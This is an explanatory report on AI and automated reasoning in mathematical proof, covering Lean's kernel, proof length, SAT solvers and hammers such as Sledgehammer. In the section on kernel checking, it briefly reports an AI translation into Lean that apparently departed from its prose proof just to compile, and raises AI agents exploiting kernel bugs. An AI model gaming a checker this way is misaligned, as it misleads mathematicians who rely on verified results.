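# AI in mathematical proof: filling in routine steps and originating new concepts

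## Proofs, proof assistants and the two kinds of work

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads by logical steps from agreed starting points to a new statement. People have tried to hand parts of this work to computers since the 1950s, when Martin Davis programmed a machine to settle statements about adding whole numbers. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) calls this arguably the first time a computer verified a logical statement. By late 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) programs were writing whole proofs, including proofs of famous open problems.

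Some of the work in a proof is filling in steps that somebody has already stated, such as confirming that two sides of an equation agree, and some is introducing a new object, method or definition. Mathematicians long expected computers to do the first kind of work and leave the second to people, and Timothy Gowers forecast in 2000 that machines would do the boring bits. How far programs have since gone beyond that is disputed, and settling the dispute depends on a few basic terms.

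A definition fixes what a word means. For example, a whole number is even if it equals twice some whole number. A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved, such as that the sum of two even numbers is even. A lemma is a result used mainly as a step towards a larger theorem, and a conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, was a conjecture from 1859 until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published an AI-written proof.

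The theorem about even numbers takes a few lines to prove in prose. If m and n are even, then by definition there are whole numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b. Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number, so m + n is even.

Readers of those lines must supply two unstated facts, that multiplication distributes over addition and that a + b is a whole number. Research papers leave out far more. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof, which leaves out nothing, as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that a computer is a practical necessity.

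Formalisation means rewriting a prose proof as code that a machine can check, and it takes work in unexpected places. The mathematician Terence Tao tried it in October 2023 on a ten-page proof about Maclaurin's inequality. According to Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, he found the hard parts easy to formalise and the simple parts surprisingly laborious. His paper took for granted that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, but in code he had to find a lemma for this and specify whether each "3" was a natural number, an integer or a real number. He had hoped to finish in a week and needed nearly a month.

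### How a proof assistant works

Tao was using Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs written as code. Other proof assistants include Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Hales ranks it as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

Someone writing a proof in Lean works on a goal, a precisely stated claim that still needs a proof, shown with the hypotheses that the proof may use. They type a tactic, a command that either solves the goal or reduces it to simpler ones, and repeat this until no goals remain. A step often uses a premise, a fact that has already been proved. Most premises come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Hales puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines from over 700 contributors.

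The official Lean textbook defines tactics as instructions for building a proof term, a complete representation of the proof. Tactics do not certify the proof themselves, because the term then goes to the kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects it.

Here is the theorem about even numbers in full, adapted from a worked example in the same Lean textbook:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

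theorem even_plus_even {m n : Nat}
    (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exists a + b
  omega
```

The first line defines n as even if there exists (∃) a natural number k with n = 2 * k. The next two lines state the theorem. Given the hypotheses `hm` that m is even and `hn` that n is even, the goal is `IsEven (m + n)`. Everything after `by` is the proof.

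The `obtain` lines unpack the hypotheses. Since m is even, m = 2 * k for some number k. The first line names that number a and records the equation m = 2 * a under the label `ha`. The second line does the same for n and b. The goal is still to show that m + n is double some number, and nothing in it indicates which number to use.

In the line `exists a + b`, the author supplies the required number, which mathematicians call a witness. This reduces the goal to the equation m + n = 2 * (a + b). The tactic `omega`, a procedure for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, then proves the equation from `ha` and `hb` without further help. If the author had typed `exists a + b + 1`, the remaining goal would have been false and `omega` would have failed.

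The whole idea of the proof is therefore contained in three symbols, and the arithmetic tactic does the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who promotes Lean, made the same point about an even smaller case in a 2020 thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*. When someone asked why Lean would not simply evaluate "2 is even" to true, he replied, "You need to input an idea, namely a value of k".

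### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, roughly as "natural number" is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a theorem, the kernel therefore works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement the author declared, counting two expressions as equal if they compute to the same thing.

For `even_plus_even`, the proof term is essentially a function with two inputs, a proof that m is even and a proof that n is even. A proof that m is even is a pair made of a number a and a proof that m = 2 * a, and the proof for n likewise contains a number b. The function takes these pairs apart and returns a new one, made of the number a + b and a proof that m + n = 2 * (a + b). The kernel checks the term piece by piece, using fixed rules for functions, pairs and equations. If the number in the returned pair were a + b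 + 1, the proof that m + n = 2 * (a + b) would not match it, and the kernel would reject the term.

The check does not depend on how anyone found the term, so unreliable search is safe here. A heuristic solver is a program that searches for a proof or a mathematical object by informed guessing, with no guarantee of success. Examples include hammers, which pass a goal to outside automatic provers, and language-model provers, in which a large language model writes proof steps or whole proofs. A language model can produce a fluent argument that is wrong, but a proof assistant requires a term, and a wrong argument yields no term that the kernel accepts. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own checkers, states that tactics "do not need to be trusted at all". Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion, and Rocq follows it too.

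Checking a proof also takes little computation compared with finding one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of Lean's newer kernels checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. A solver can make thousands of bad guesses for one good one, because the bad ones use computing time but leave no false theorem behind.

The guarantee is narrower than "checked in Lean" suggests, and it depends on the kernel having no bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, the kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about whole numbers, because of a programming error. The developers fixed the error within an hour of the report. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them. Joachim Breitner built one, con-leche,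 with heavy use of AI, and it comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that set theory is consistent. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the Riemann hypothesis proof when it appeared, as Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche*. He adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being asked to.

A wrong statement is harder to guard against, because no kernel can detect it. Buzzard gives an example in a 2026 post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip is harmless, since a false statement has no proof. A slip that made the statement too weak would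 do damage, because the weaker statement might well have a proof, and the kernel would accept it. Lean's developers warn in the reference manual that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommend stricter tests for both.

The check also does not cover a prose proof published alongside the code. An AI system translating prose into Lean can depart from the written argument to get something that compiles. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean and prose proofs do not correspond. The formal theorem stands either way, but readers cannot be sure that the kernel checked the written argument.

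### A five-level scale

The categories "filling in" and "originating" are too coarse for judging real proofs. The scale below sorts contributions by what the solver, human or machine, had to supply. It is specific to this report and is not an established standard.

1. Closing a stated goal. The claim and its hypotheses are given, and the solver supplies the proof, as `omega` did with m + n = 2 * (a + b).
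2. Choosing intermediate lemmas. The theorem is given, and the solver breaks it into smaller claims that together imply it.
3. Finding a construction. The solver supplies a specific object, such as a graph, a point set or an algorithm, whose existence proves or refutes the claim. The witness a + b is a very small one.
4. Devising or combining methods. The solver supplies a way of attacking the problem that nobody had brought to bear on it.
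5. Introducing a concept. The solver supplies a new definition or framework in which people can state and prove results.

One project involved work at several levels. In 2023 Tao, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers whose members have unusually few distinct sums. Gowers, Green and Tao had got stuck on it in the early 2000s. According to Hartnett, they found the proof by combining techniques from probability theory that Manners had developed with earlier ideas of Gowers (level 4). Tao then led a project to formalise the result in Lean. He split the argument into lemmas of about five lines each, where a normal paper might use twenty lines (level 2), and posted lists of them for volunteers to claim and prove (level 1).

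The level numbers do not measure difficulty. Every program may fail for months to prove a single stated goal, while a new definition may fit on one line. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academic research, describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove". The effort had gone into the preliminaries, which were level 5 work, and once they were right the proof took only a few pages of ordinary group theory.

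The levels still correspond to real differences between programs. Ju and Dong note that purely symbolic deduction, which derives everything that follows from given facts, cannot introduce a new geometric object. AlphaGeometry, a program for olympiad geometry problems, therefore pairs a deduction engine (level 1) with a language model that proposes extra points to draw (level 3). Ju and Dong also judge that programs that evolve constructions against a scoring function do not frame concepts. They wrote in May 2026, before that autumn's AI proofs.

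### Why the line moves

Whether a step is routine depends on the tools available and is a separate question from its level. Even the witness in the even-number proof need not come from a person. *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook built on Mathlib, proves a similar theorem, that any multiple of an even number is even. Its first proof names a witness by hand. A later proof names no witness and instead gives a list of rules about parity to the simplifier, a tactic that rewrites a goal with stored rules. People using these rules do not have to come up with the idea again, because someone already did when proving them.

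The same has happened on a much larger scale. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. Both projects translated proofs that people already had, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how well AI can discover new ones. But until about 2025 this translation took skills that few people had.

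In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) builds this movement into a rule for judging papers. An evaluator should give no credit for any part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and should credit what is left: choosing the problem, a decisive observation, new concepts, the organisation of a theory. An awkward consequence is that a lemma credited one year may earn nothing the next.

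In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) tabulates by date how language models felt to someone doing research mathematics. They were "toys" in 2024 and useful "sometimes" by early autumn 2025, and the entry for early 2026 is "holy god". Dynomight puts the gain in personal productivity at only about 50 per cent, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Doing mathematics also involves thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the results until they are clear, and AI is still weak at parts of that.

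## Why a new definition can shorten a proof

Reorganising results around a better definition can make them clearer and their proofs shorter. Sometimes, without the definition, a proof would be too long for anyone to write down. Logicians and computer scientists have measured exactly how much shorter definitions can make proofs, and they often introduce the subject with a puzzle about dominoes.

### The mutilated chessboard

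An 8 × 8 chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares, so 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, have exactly the right area to cover it. A domino can go in 108 positions on this board, and a search through the combinations tries a vast number of arrangements that fail only near the end.

The colours of the squares give a short proof that 31 dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the remaining squares are 30 of one colour and 32 of the other.

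John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, turned the puzzle into a challenge for programmers in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964), which states it as 15 sentences of formal logic. His symbols express that one number follows another, or that a square shares a domino with its right-hand neighbour, but none of them expresses colour. He could not see how to translate the counting argument into the proof methods of the time, and he conjectured that the problem would be very difficult for proof programs.

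A program that works only with the symbols in the problem has no colours to count. Somebody must first define them, for instance by calling a square black if the sum of its row and column numbers is even, and a question about dominoes doesn't suggest that definition. With the right definitions, the rest is easy to formalise. In *A simple formalization and proof for the mutilated chess board*, Paulson (1996) checked the argument in Isabelle, had trouble only with some lemmas about the sizes of finite sets, and called the exercise "an object lesson in choosing a good formalization".

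### Resolution and the pigeonhole principle

To show that no short proof exists without the definition, one needs fixed rules for what counts as a step. Many automatic provers use a rule called resolution, which works on clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, such as "x or not y", at least one of which must hold. From "A or x" and "B or not x", resolution derives "A or B", because A must hold if x is false and B must hold if x is true. If repeated steps lead to the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot hold, the original clauses contradict one another.

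SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a list of clauses can all be true together, mostly reason this way. They guess values for some variables and work out the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they record a new clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. Resolution can derive each recorded clause.

The standard test for resolution is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each needs its own. Let p(i,j) mean that pigeon i is in hole j. One clause for each pigeon requires it to have some hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons forbids them to share it. With three pigeons and two holes there are nine clauses:

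```
p(1,1) ∨ p(1,2)      ¬p(1,1) ∨ ¬p(2,1)      ¬p(1,2) ∨ ¬p(2,2)
p(2,1) ∨ p(2,2)      ¬p(1,1) ∨ ¬p(3,1)      ¬p(1,2) ∨ ¬p(3,2)
p(3,1) ∨ p(3,2)      ¬p(2,1) ∨ ¬p(3,1)      ¬p(2,2) ∨ ¬p(3,2)
```

Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the size of such a formula bounds the length of its shortest resolution proof. The number of steps grows at least exponentially with the number of holes. In their *Computability and Complexity* lecture notes, Nordström and de Rezende (2023) describe resolution as unable to count.

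They explain the result through Pavel Pudlák's courtroom game. A defendant claims that every pigeon has its own hole. A prosecutor asks whether particular pigeons are in particular holes, notes the answers on a record, and may cross out old notes. The prosecutor follows an instruction book with one page for every record that can arise, and wins once the record shows two pigeons in one hole or a pigeon with no hole left. A short resolution proof would give the prosecutor a book with few pages that guarantees a win, so to rule out a short proof it is enough to show that every such book has many pages.

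The defendant secretly assigns n/4 random pigeons to n/4 random holes and answers accordingly. The defendant places any other pigeon only when the prosecutor has ruled out half the holes for it. Before winning, the prosecutor must hold detailed notes on n/4 pigeons at once. Any one such set of notes is consistent with only a tiny fraction of the possible secret assignments, so a book that covers them all needs exponentially many pages.

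Haken's theorem concerns the shortest resolution proof that exists, so a solver restricted to resolution would need exponentially many steps even if it chose perfectly at each one. The same holds for the mutilated chessboard problem. *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles* (Dantchev, 2002) proves a tight lower bound for it.

### Cook's definition

Grigori Tseitin had proposed a way round such limits, called extended resolution. At any point in the proof, one may introduce a new variable and add clauses that define it in terms of existing ones. This is safe, because any assignment of true and false to the old variables also fixes the new one. Stephen Cook used it in 1976 to give a short proof of the pigeonhole principle. For pigeons 1 to n and holes 1 to n − 1, he defined

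```
q(i,j) ↔ p(i,j) ∨ (p(i,n) ∧ p(n+1,j))
```

where ↔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". The definition removes pigeon n + 1 and hole n. A pigeon that was in hole n moves into the place that pigeon n + 1 has vacated, and every other pigeon stays where it was. If n + 1 pigeons had fitted into n holes, the rearranged n pigeons would fit into n − 1 holes.

With three pigeons and two holes, there are two new variables, q(1,1) and q(2,1), for two pigeons and one hole. The definition of q(1,1) supplies the clauses q(1,1) ∨ ¬p(1,1) and q(1,1) ∨ ¬p(1,2) ∨ ¬p(3,1), and five resolution steps then prove that q(1,1) is true:

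```
1. q(1,1) ∨ p(1,2)     from p(1,1) ∨ p(1,2) and q(1,1) ∨ ¬p(1,1)
2. q(1,1) ∨ ¬p(3,2)    from 1 and ¬p(1,2) ∨ ¬p(3,2)
3. q(1,1) ∨ p(3,1)     from 2 and p(3,1) ∨ p(3,2)
4. q(1,1) ∨ ¬p(1,2)    from 3 and q(1,1) ∨ ¬p(1,2) ∨ ¬p(3,1)
5. q(1,1)              from 1 and 4
```

Pigeon 1 is in either hole 1 or hole 2. If it is in hole 2, pigeon 3 must be in hole 1, and pigeon 1 takes its place. The same steps prove q(2,1). But q(1,1) and q(2,1) cannot both hold, because every way of making both true puts two original pigeons in one hole. For example, if pigeon 1 was in hole 1 and pigeon 2 moved there from hole 2 to replace pigeon 3, then pigeons 1 and 3 shared hole 1. The proof now has two pigeons and one hole, an immediate contradiction.

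For larger n, Cook repeated the step until one hole remained. In *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022) counted the clauses this adds, which number roughly n⁴/4 in general and 26,169,100 for 100 holes. They cut the 100-hole total to 2,456,527 by defining more variables, each true when no pigeon from a small group is in a given hole. But definitions add clauses too, and for up to seven holes the shortest known proof comes from an ordinary SAT solver that defines no new variables.

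A definition is only an abbreviation, but Buss and Dunn (2002) explain in *Propositional Proof Complexity* that replacing each new variable with the formula it stands for would not keep the proof short. Each variable refers to three variables from the round before, so the formulas roughly triple in size every round. Going from ten holes to one takes nine rounds, so a single variable at the end would expand into 19,683 occurrences of the original variables.

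Yet the pigeonhole principle does not need new variables. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives short proofs without them, in a system whose lines can be arbitrarily complicated formulas instead of clauses. These proofs work by counting. Resolution has no compact way to express a count, and Cook's variables make up for that. It is much less clear how much definitions shorten proofs in systems with richer lines. Buss and Dunn noted in 2002 that researchers had very few examples to compare, though they expected a gap.

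### What lemmas save

Lemmas also shorten proofs, and logicians study them through a rule called cut. If the hypotheses imply a lemma L, and the hypotheses together with L imply the goal, then by cut the hypotheses imply the goal. Every other rule in the systems they use to study cut builds a goal from pieces that already occur in it. But L can be any statement, so a program working backwards from the goal has no list of candidates to choose from.

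Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that one can rewrite any proof that uses cut as a proof that does not. *The Logic Notes*, an online textbook, describes the procedure, which removes one cut at a time. The rewritten proof is longer because it repeats the argument for a lemma at each place where the original proof used that lemma.

Suppose that 0 has some property, and that whenever x has it, so does x + 1. One can prove that 1,024 has the property by applying this rule 1,024 times. A shorter proof uses the rule twice to prove a lemma that the property passes from x to x + 2, then uses that lemma twice to get from x to x + 4, and so on. The tenth lemma reaches x + 1,024, and each lemma takes only two applications.

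That saving is exponential, but Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed in 1979 that it can be far greater when the lemmas themselves become more complicated at each stage. Orevkov's *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979) constructs a series of formulas whose proofs with cut grow only in proportion to their place in the series. Without cut, the proofs outgrow every fixed tower of exponentials. One formula early in the series has a proof of at most 253 lines with cut, while resolution needs at least 10^19200 clauses, too many to write out however good the search is.

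Most lemmas save far less than Orevkov's, but the effect also appears in computer proofs. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) added reusable lemmas to the standard proof format for SAT solvers. Their tests included Mycielski graphs, networks that contain no triangles but need many colours if neighbouring points are to have different ones. For the largest of these graphs, the proof took 248,343 steps with reusable lemmas and 1,653,905 without them.

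Cut and definitions work together. In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Donald Knuth compares adding a new variable to using a lemma. The lemma in Cook's proof is that the rearranged pigeons also fit, and the new variables make it possible to state this in a few short clauses. On the five-level scale, choosing a lemma in the existing vocabulary is level 2 and supplying new vocabulary is level 5, although Cook's q is a very modest concept.

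### Solvers that add their own clauses

McCarthy's puzzle remained hard for SAT solvers. In the 2018 SAT Competition, no entrant solved the 19 × 19 or 20 × 20 version within 5,000 seconds. Kissat, a leading solver, can produce a proof for the 20 × 20 board, but Bryant and colleagues found that the proof has over 65 million clauses.

An ordinary solver adds only clauses that follow from the ones it has. SaDiCaL, a solver by Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere, may also add a clause that does not follow, provided that it cannot turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. Before each new guess, SaDiCaL builds a small side problem whose solution would show that it can safely abandon the current combination of values. If it finds a solution, it adds a clause that rules the combination out. *Encoding Redundancy for Satisfaction-Driven Clause Learning* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019)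 reports that SaDiCaL proved the 18 × 18 board impossible in 43.88 seconds. In the competition, one solver had needed 828 seconds and the others had timed out. SaDiCaL was slower than ordinary solvers on many easier problems, because the side problems take time.

In proofs from a related solver, the three researchers unexpectedly found that some of the added clauses were very short and described a way of swapping dominoes. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly above the other, fill a 2 × 2 block, and so do two vertical dominoes side by side. Any complete covering that contains the horizontal pair can therefore be changed into one with the vertical pair, so a proof may forbid the horizontal pair everywhere. A similar swap lets a proof forbid a horizontal domino on top of two vertical ones.

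*Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019) describes a program that adds these clauses for every position on the board and leaves the remaining cases to an ordinary solver. The proof for the 20 × 20 board has 7,598 added clauses, and the method reached 50 × 50. The argument does not use the colours of the squares. The clue came from the solver, but people recognised the pattern and turned it into a general method.

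Other solvers introduce definitions. The one in Bryant and Heule's *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) uses decision diagrams, compact flowcharts for true-or-false functions. It defines a new variable for each node of a diagram and so writes an extended-resolution proof as it runs. For the chessboard, it scans from left to right, tracking which sets of dominoes can cross from one column to the next. This method and a later one based on arithmetic reached boards of 128 × 128.

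In 2026, Bryant and colleagues produced proofs for boards larger than 1,000 × 1,000 by encoding the arithmetic directly in the proof. Each horizontal domino gets a weight of 1 or 2 according to the colour of its left-hand square, and new variables record the total weight for each column, modulo 3. The first column forces the total to be 2, each later column leaves it unchanged, and the last column requires it to be 1, which is a contradiction. Modulo 3, the weights 1 and 2 are the same as 1 and −1, so this is the colour count again, but each counter needs only three values. Their reusable lemmas made the 1,000 × 1,000 proof more than nine times smaller. Checking is now the bottleneck, and they could verify proofs only up to 420 × 420.

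People designed those counters and lemmas, but some automation has followed. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers that a computer has tailored to one family of problems. The baseline solver solved two of five test chessboards, while a tailored solver that detects the underlying matching problem and turns it into counting constraints solved all five. That solver's proof format allows sums as steps, and adding up the covering conditions by colour gives the false inequality 32 ≤ 30. Two other tailored solvers, restricted to proof formats built from clauses, solved three boards and one board respectively.

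### Choosing among definitions

Lean and the other proof assistants allow any definition and any lemma, so Haken's bound does not limit proofs written in them. The difficulty is choosing useful ones. The pigeonhole formula for 20 holes has 420 variables, and there are 351,960 ways to define a new variable from just two of them or their negations. Cook's proof for 20 holes introduces 2,660 variables, all from one pattern. None of the theorems about proof length gives a way to find that pattern, and early attempts to make solvers choose useful new variables had limited success. Bryant and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of lemmas to future work.

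People do not always learn more from a shorter proof. The colouring argument, the domino swaps and the modulo-3 counters all give short proofs of the same fact. Heule, Kiesl and Biere argue that programs should look for their own short arguments and need not imitate human thinking, which seems right for settling whether a board can be covered. But the swaps reduce the number of cases without showing why the rest fail, and a solver still has to work through them. The colouring argument shows why, and it applies unchanged to a board with any two squares of the same colour removed. Measures based on length, such as scoring definitions by how much they compress a library, can miss this difference.

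## How hammers close a stated step automatically

Given a goal, a hammer searches for a short proof from premises already in the library, which users would otherwise have to find and cite themselves. Someone else still has to choose which lemmas to prove and which definitions to use.

The most widely used hammer is Sledgehammer, which has been part of Isabelle since 2007. It selects premises, translates them, runs several automatic provers, trims the result, rebuilds the proof inside Isabelle and tests it. Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow (2025), in *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, ran it on this small goal about natural numbers:

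```
0 < i ⟶ x ≤ x^i
```

The arrow means "implies". If x is 0, the claim holds because no natural number is below 0. If x is at least 1, multiplying a power of x by x never makes it smaller. The hypothesis 0 < i is necessary, since 5 is larger than 5⁰ = 1.

### Selecting premises

Automatic provers slow down when they have too many premises, so Sledgehammer first selects about 50 to 1,000 of them, depending on the prover. One of its selection methods, MePo, starts with the symbols in the goal. It ranks library theorems higher if they contain more of those symbols and fewer others. It then selects the top-ranked theorems, adds their symbols to those from the goal and repeats the ranking.

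The example goal contains the symbols 0, <, ≤ and ^. The library theorem `self_le_power`, which is 1 ≤ a ⟶ 0 < n ⟶ a ≤ a^n, contains all four and only one other, the number 1. After selecting this theorem, MePo adds 1 to the set of symbols, which raises the rank of the theorem 1 = Suc 0, where Suc n is the number after n. But the symbols in this goal are common, and MePo works best with unusual ones, as Blanchette (2025) explains in *Hammering Away*, the user's guide to Sledgehammer. By default, Sledgehammer therefore combines MePo with MaSh, which learns from earlier proofs.

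Newer selectors use language models to compare texts. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, trained a small model E that turns any goal or premise into a vector, a list of numbers. For a goal s, their selector computes

```
sim(u, v)    = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)
select(s, k) = the k premises p with the largest sim(E(s), E(p))
```

The first line is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Training on 5.8 million goal-premise pairs from Mathlib proofs moved the vectors in each pair closer together and moved the goal's vector away from those of premises its proof did not use. On 500 test theorems, the 32 top-ranked premises included an average of 72.7 per cent of the premises used in the human proof, compared with 42.1 per cent for a Lean version of MePo.

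Including an irrelevant premise hurts a hammer less than omitting a needed one, but too many premises reduce the number of goals it proves. In *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer* (2022), Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues varied the number of premises supplied for 5,000 Isabelle goals. The solver cvc5 proved 1,309 goals with 16 premises, 2,779 with 512 and 2,669 with 1,024. A weaker solver, Princess, proved 1,734 with 64 premises and only 172 with 1,024.

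### Translation and search

Most automatic provers work in first-order logic, which can make claims about all objects but not about all functions or all properties. Isabelle's logic can do both, so Sledgehammer has to translate. It also negates the goal, because the provers look for a contradiction, mostly with refinements of resolution. With the premises that turn out to matter, the translated example looks roughly like this:

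```
negated goal       less(0, i)
                   ¬le(x, pow(x, i))
self_le_power      ¬le(1, a) ∨ ¬less(0, n) ∨ le(a, pow(a, n))
zero_le_power      ¬le(0, a) ∨ le(0, pow(a, n))
not_less_eq_eq     le(m, n) ∨ le(Suc(n), m)
extremum_uniqueI   ¬le(a, 0) ∨ a = 0
nat_1              1 = Suc(0)
```

Here x and i are fixed numbers, while a, m and n can take any value. The real problem also contains type information and hundreds of other premises. Types matter because `extremum_uniqueI` holds for natural numbers but not for integers. Without type information, a prover could apply it to −1, which is below 0, and conclude that −1 = 0.

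In *Sledgehammer*, a blog post on the tool's history, Paulson (2022) writes that the greatest flaw of the first version was its unsound translation. Users regularly received "proofs" that Isabelle could not run. The kernel kept false theorems out, but the users had wasted their time.

Functions that appear as arguments need special treatment. For example, Isabelle's library contains the theorem that filtering a list by test Q and then by test P gives the same list as filtering once by "Q and P". First-order logic has no way to write the combined test inside another expression, so the translation can give the test a name, such as c, and add a premise that defines c. In *crush*, He, Zhang and Gupta (2026) describe a Lean tool that treats every function as an object and applies it with a symbol `app`, so that f(y) becomes app(f, y). They proved in Lean that this encoding is sound for the functions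 it covers.

Sledgehammer then runs several provers in parallel, for 30 seconds by default. On the example, a solver called veriT found a proof that used the five premises above. They give a contradiction in six steps:

```
1. ¬le(1, x)          from self_le_power with a = x, n = i, and the negated goal
2. ¬le(Suc(0), x)     from 1 and nat_1
3. le(x, 0)           from 2 and not_less_eq_eq with m = x, n = 0
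4. x = 0              from 3 and extremum_uniqueI with a = x
5. le(0, pow(0, i))   from 3, 4 and zero_le_power with a = 0, n = i
6. contradiction      from 4, 5 and the negated goal
```

Running several provers helps because they succeed on different goals. In the test by Desharnais and colleagues, cvc5 proved 2,859 of the 5,000 goals in its best configuration, and 15 more runs with other provers and settings raised the total to 3,440. Giving a prover more time helps less, since half of cvc5's proofs took at most 0.3 seconds.

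### Rebuilding the proof

Provers often use more premises than they need, so Sledgehammer reruns the successful prover on subsets of its premises to find a smaller set that still works. It then usually discards the outside prover's proof and keeps the list of premises. Metis, a small prover inside Isabelle, has to find its own proof from that list, and Isabelle's kernel checks every step. Metis is weaker than the outside provers, but it starts from a handful of premises instead of hundreds. It proved the example from the five premises in 82 milliseconds.

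Sledgehammer tries several tactics on the short list and offers the user the fastest. Since 2025 it can also read off the values that metis substituted for the variables. With those values filled in, Isabelle's general-purpose tactic `auto` needs only 7 milliseconds and two premises:

```
¬(x ≤ 0) ⟷ Suc 0 ≤ x
1 ≤ x ⟶ 0 < i ⟶ x ≤ x^i
```

A reader can also see from the pair why the goal holds. Either x is 0 or it is at least 1, and the second line covers the harder case. Without the values, `auto` fails. On a goal from Tarski's geometry, cvc5 found a proof that metis could not reproduce within a second, and filling in the values cut the time to 50 milliseconds.

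Metis has no built-in arithmetic, so it may fail to reproduce a proof by an SMT solver, a type of prover that combines logic with procedures for arithmetic and other theories. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (Clune, Barbosa and Avigad, 2026) describes two alternatives. Isabelle's `smt` tactic replays the solver's proof step by step, and SMTCoq, a tool for Rocq, checks the solver's record of its proof with a program proved correct. Both follow the original proof closely, but the finished file may then depend on the solver, and a change as small as renaming a variable can make a solver fail.

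The Lean tactic QuerySMT keeps only hints from the SMT solver cvc5. One test goal was to show that if a function on the integers never takes the same value twice and has a smallest value, then all its other values are strictly larger. The Lean provers grind and Duper each failed to prove this alone. With cvc5's hints, grind proved three arithmetic facts and Duper combined them into a proof. The user gets an ordinary Lean proof that does not call cvc5.

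### Other hammers and Lean's own tactics

CoqHammer, for Rocq, and HOLyHammer, for the HOL family of proof assistants, use the same approach as Sledgehammer. CoqHammer sends first-order problems to E, Vampire and Z3, then rebuilds their proofs with its own tactics.

Lean had no general-purpose hammer until Zhu and colleagues released LeanHammer in 2025. One obstacle is that Lean's types can depend on values. For example, `BitVec 4` is the type of strings of four bits, and the 4 is a number that a theorem may be about. Translators cover only part of this type system. Another difficulty is that Lean allows types with no members, while the provers' logic requires every type to have at least one.

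LeanHammer combines search by an outside prover with aesop, a Lean tactic that applies rules from a list and explores the most promising branches first. In one example, the goal is to prove that y and the greatest common divisor of x and y divide each other exactly when y divides x. Aesop splits the goal into its two directions. For the first, the prover Zipperposition finds a proof using two of the 16 top-ranked premises, and Duper rebuilds it. The second needs the premise ranked 18th, but LeanHammer sends Zipperposition only the top 16. Aesop considers the top 32 and applies that premise directly, leaving two easy goals.

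Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) connect Lean to the prover Vampire in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*. They modified Vampire to record the substitutions and reorderings in each step, and their tool turns each step into a small Lean lemma. The user has to name the premises because the tool does not yet select them from the whole library. Mathematicians had already used Vampire extensively in research. In the large collaboration described in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), participants rebuilt the proofs in Lean instead of trusting the prover.

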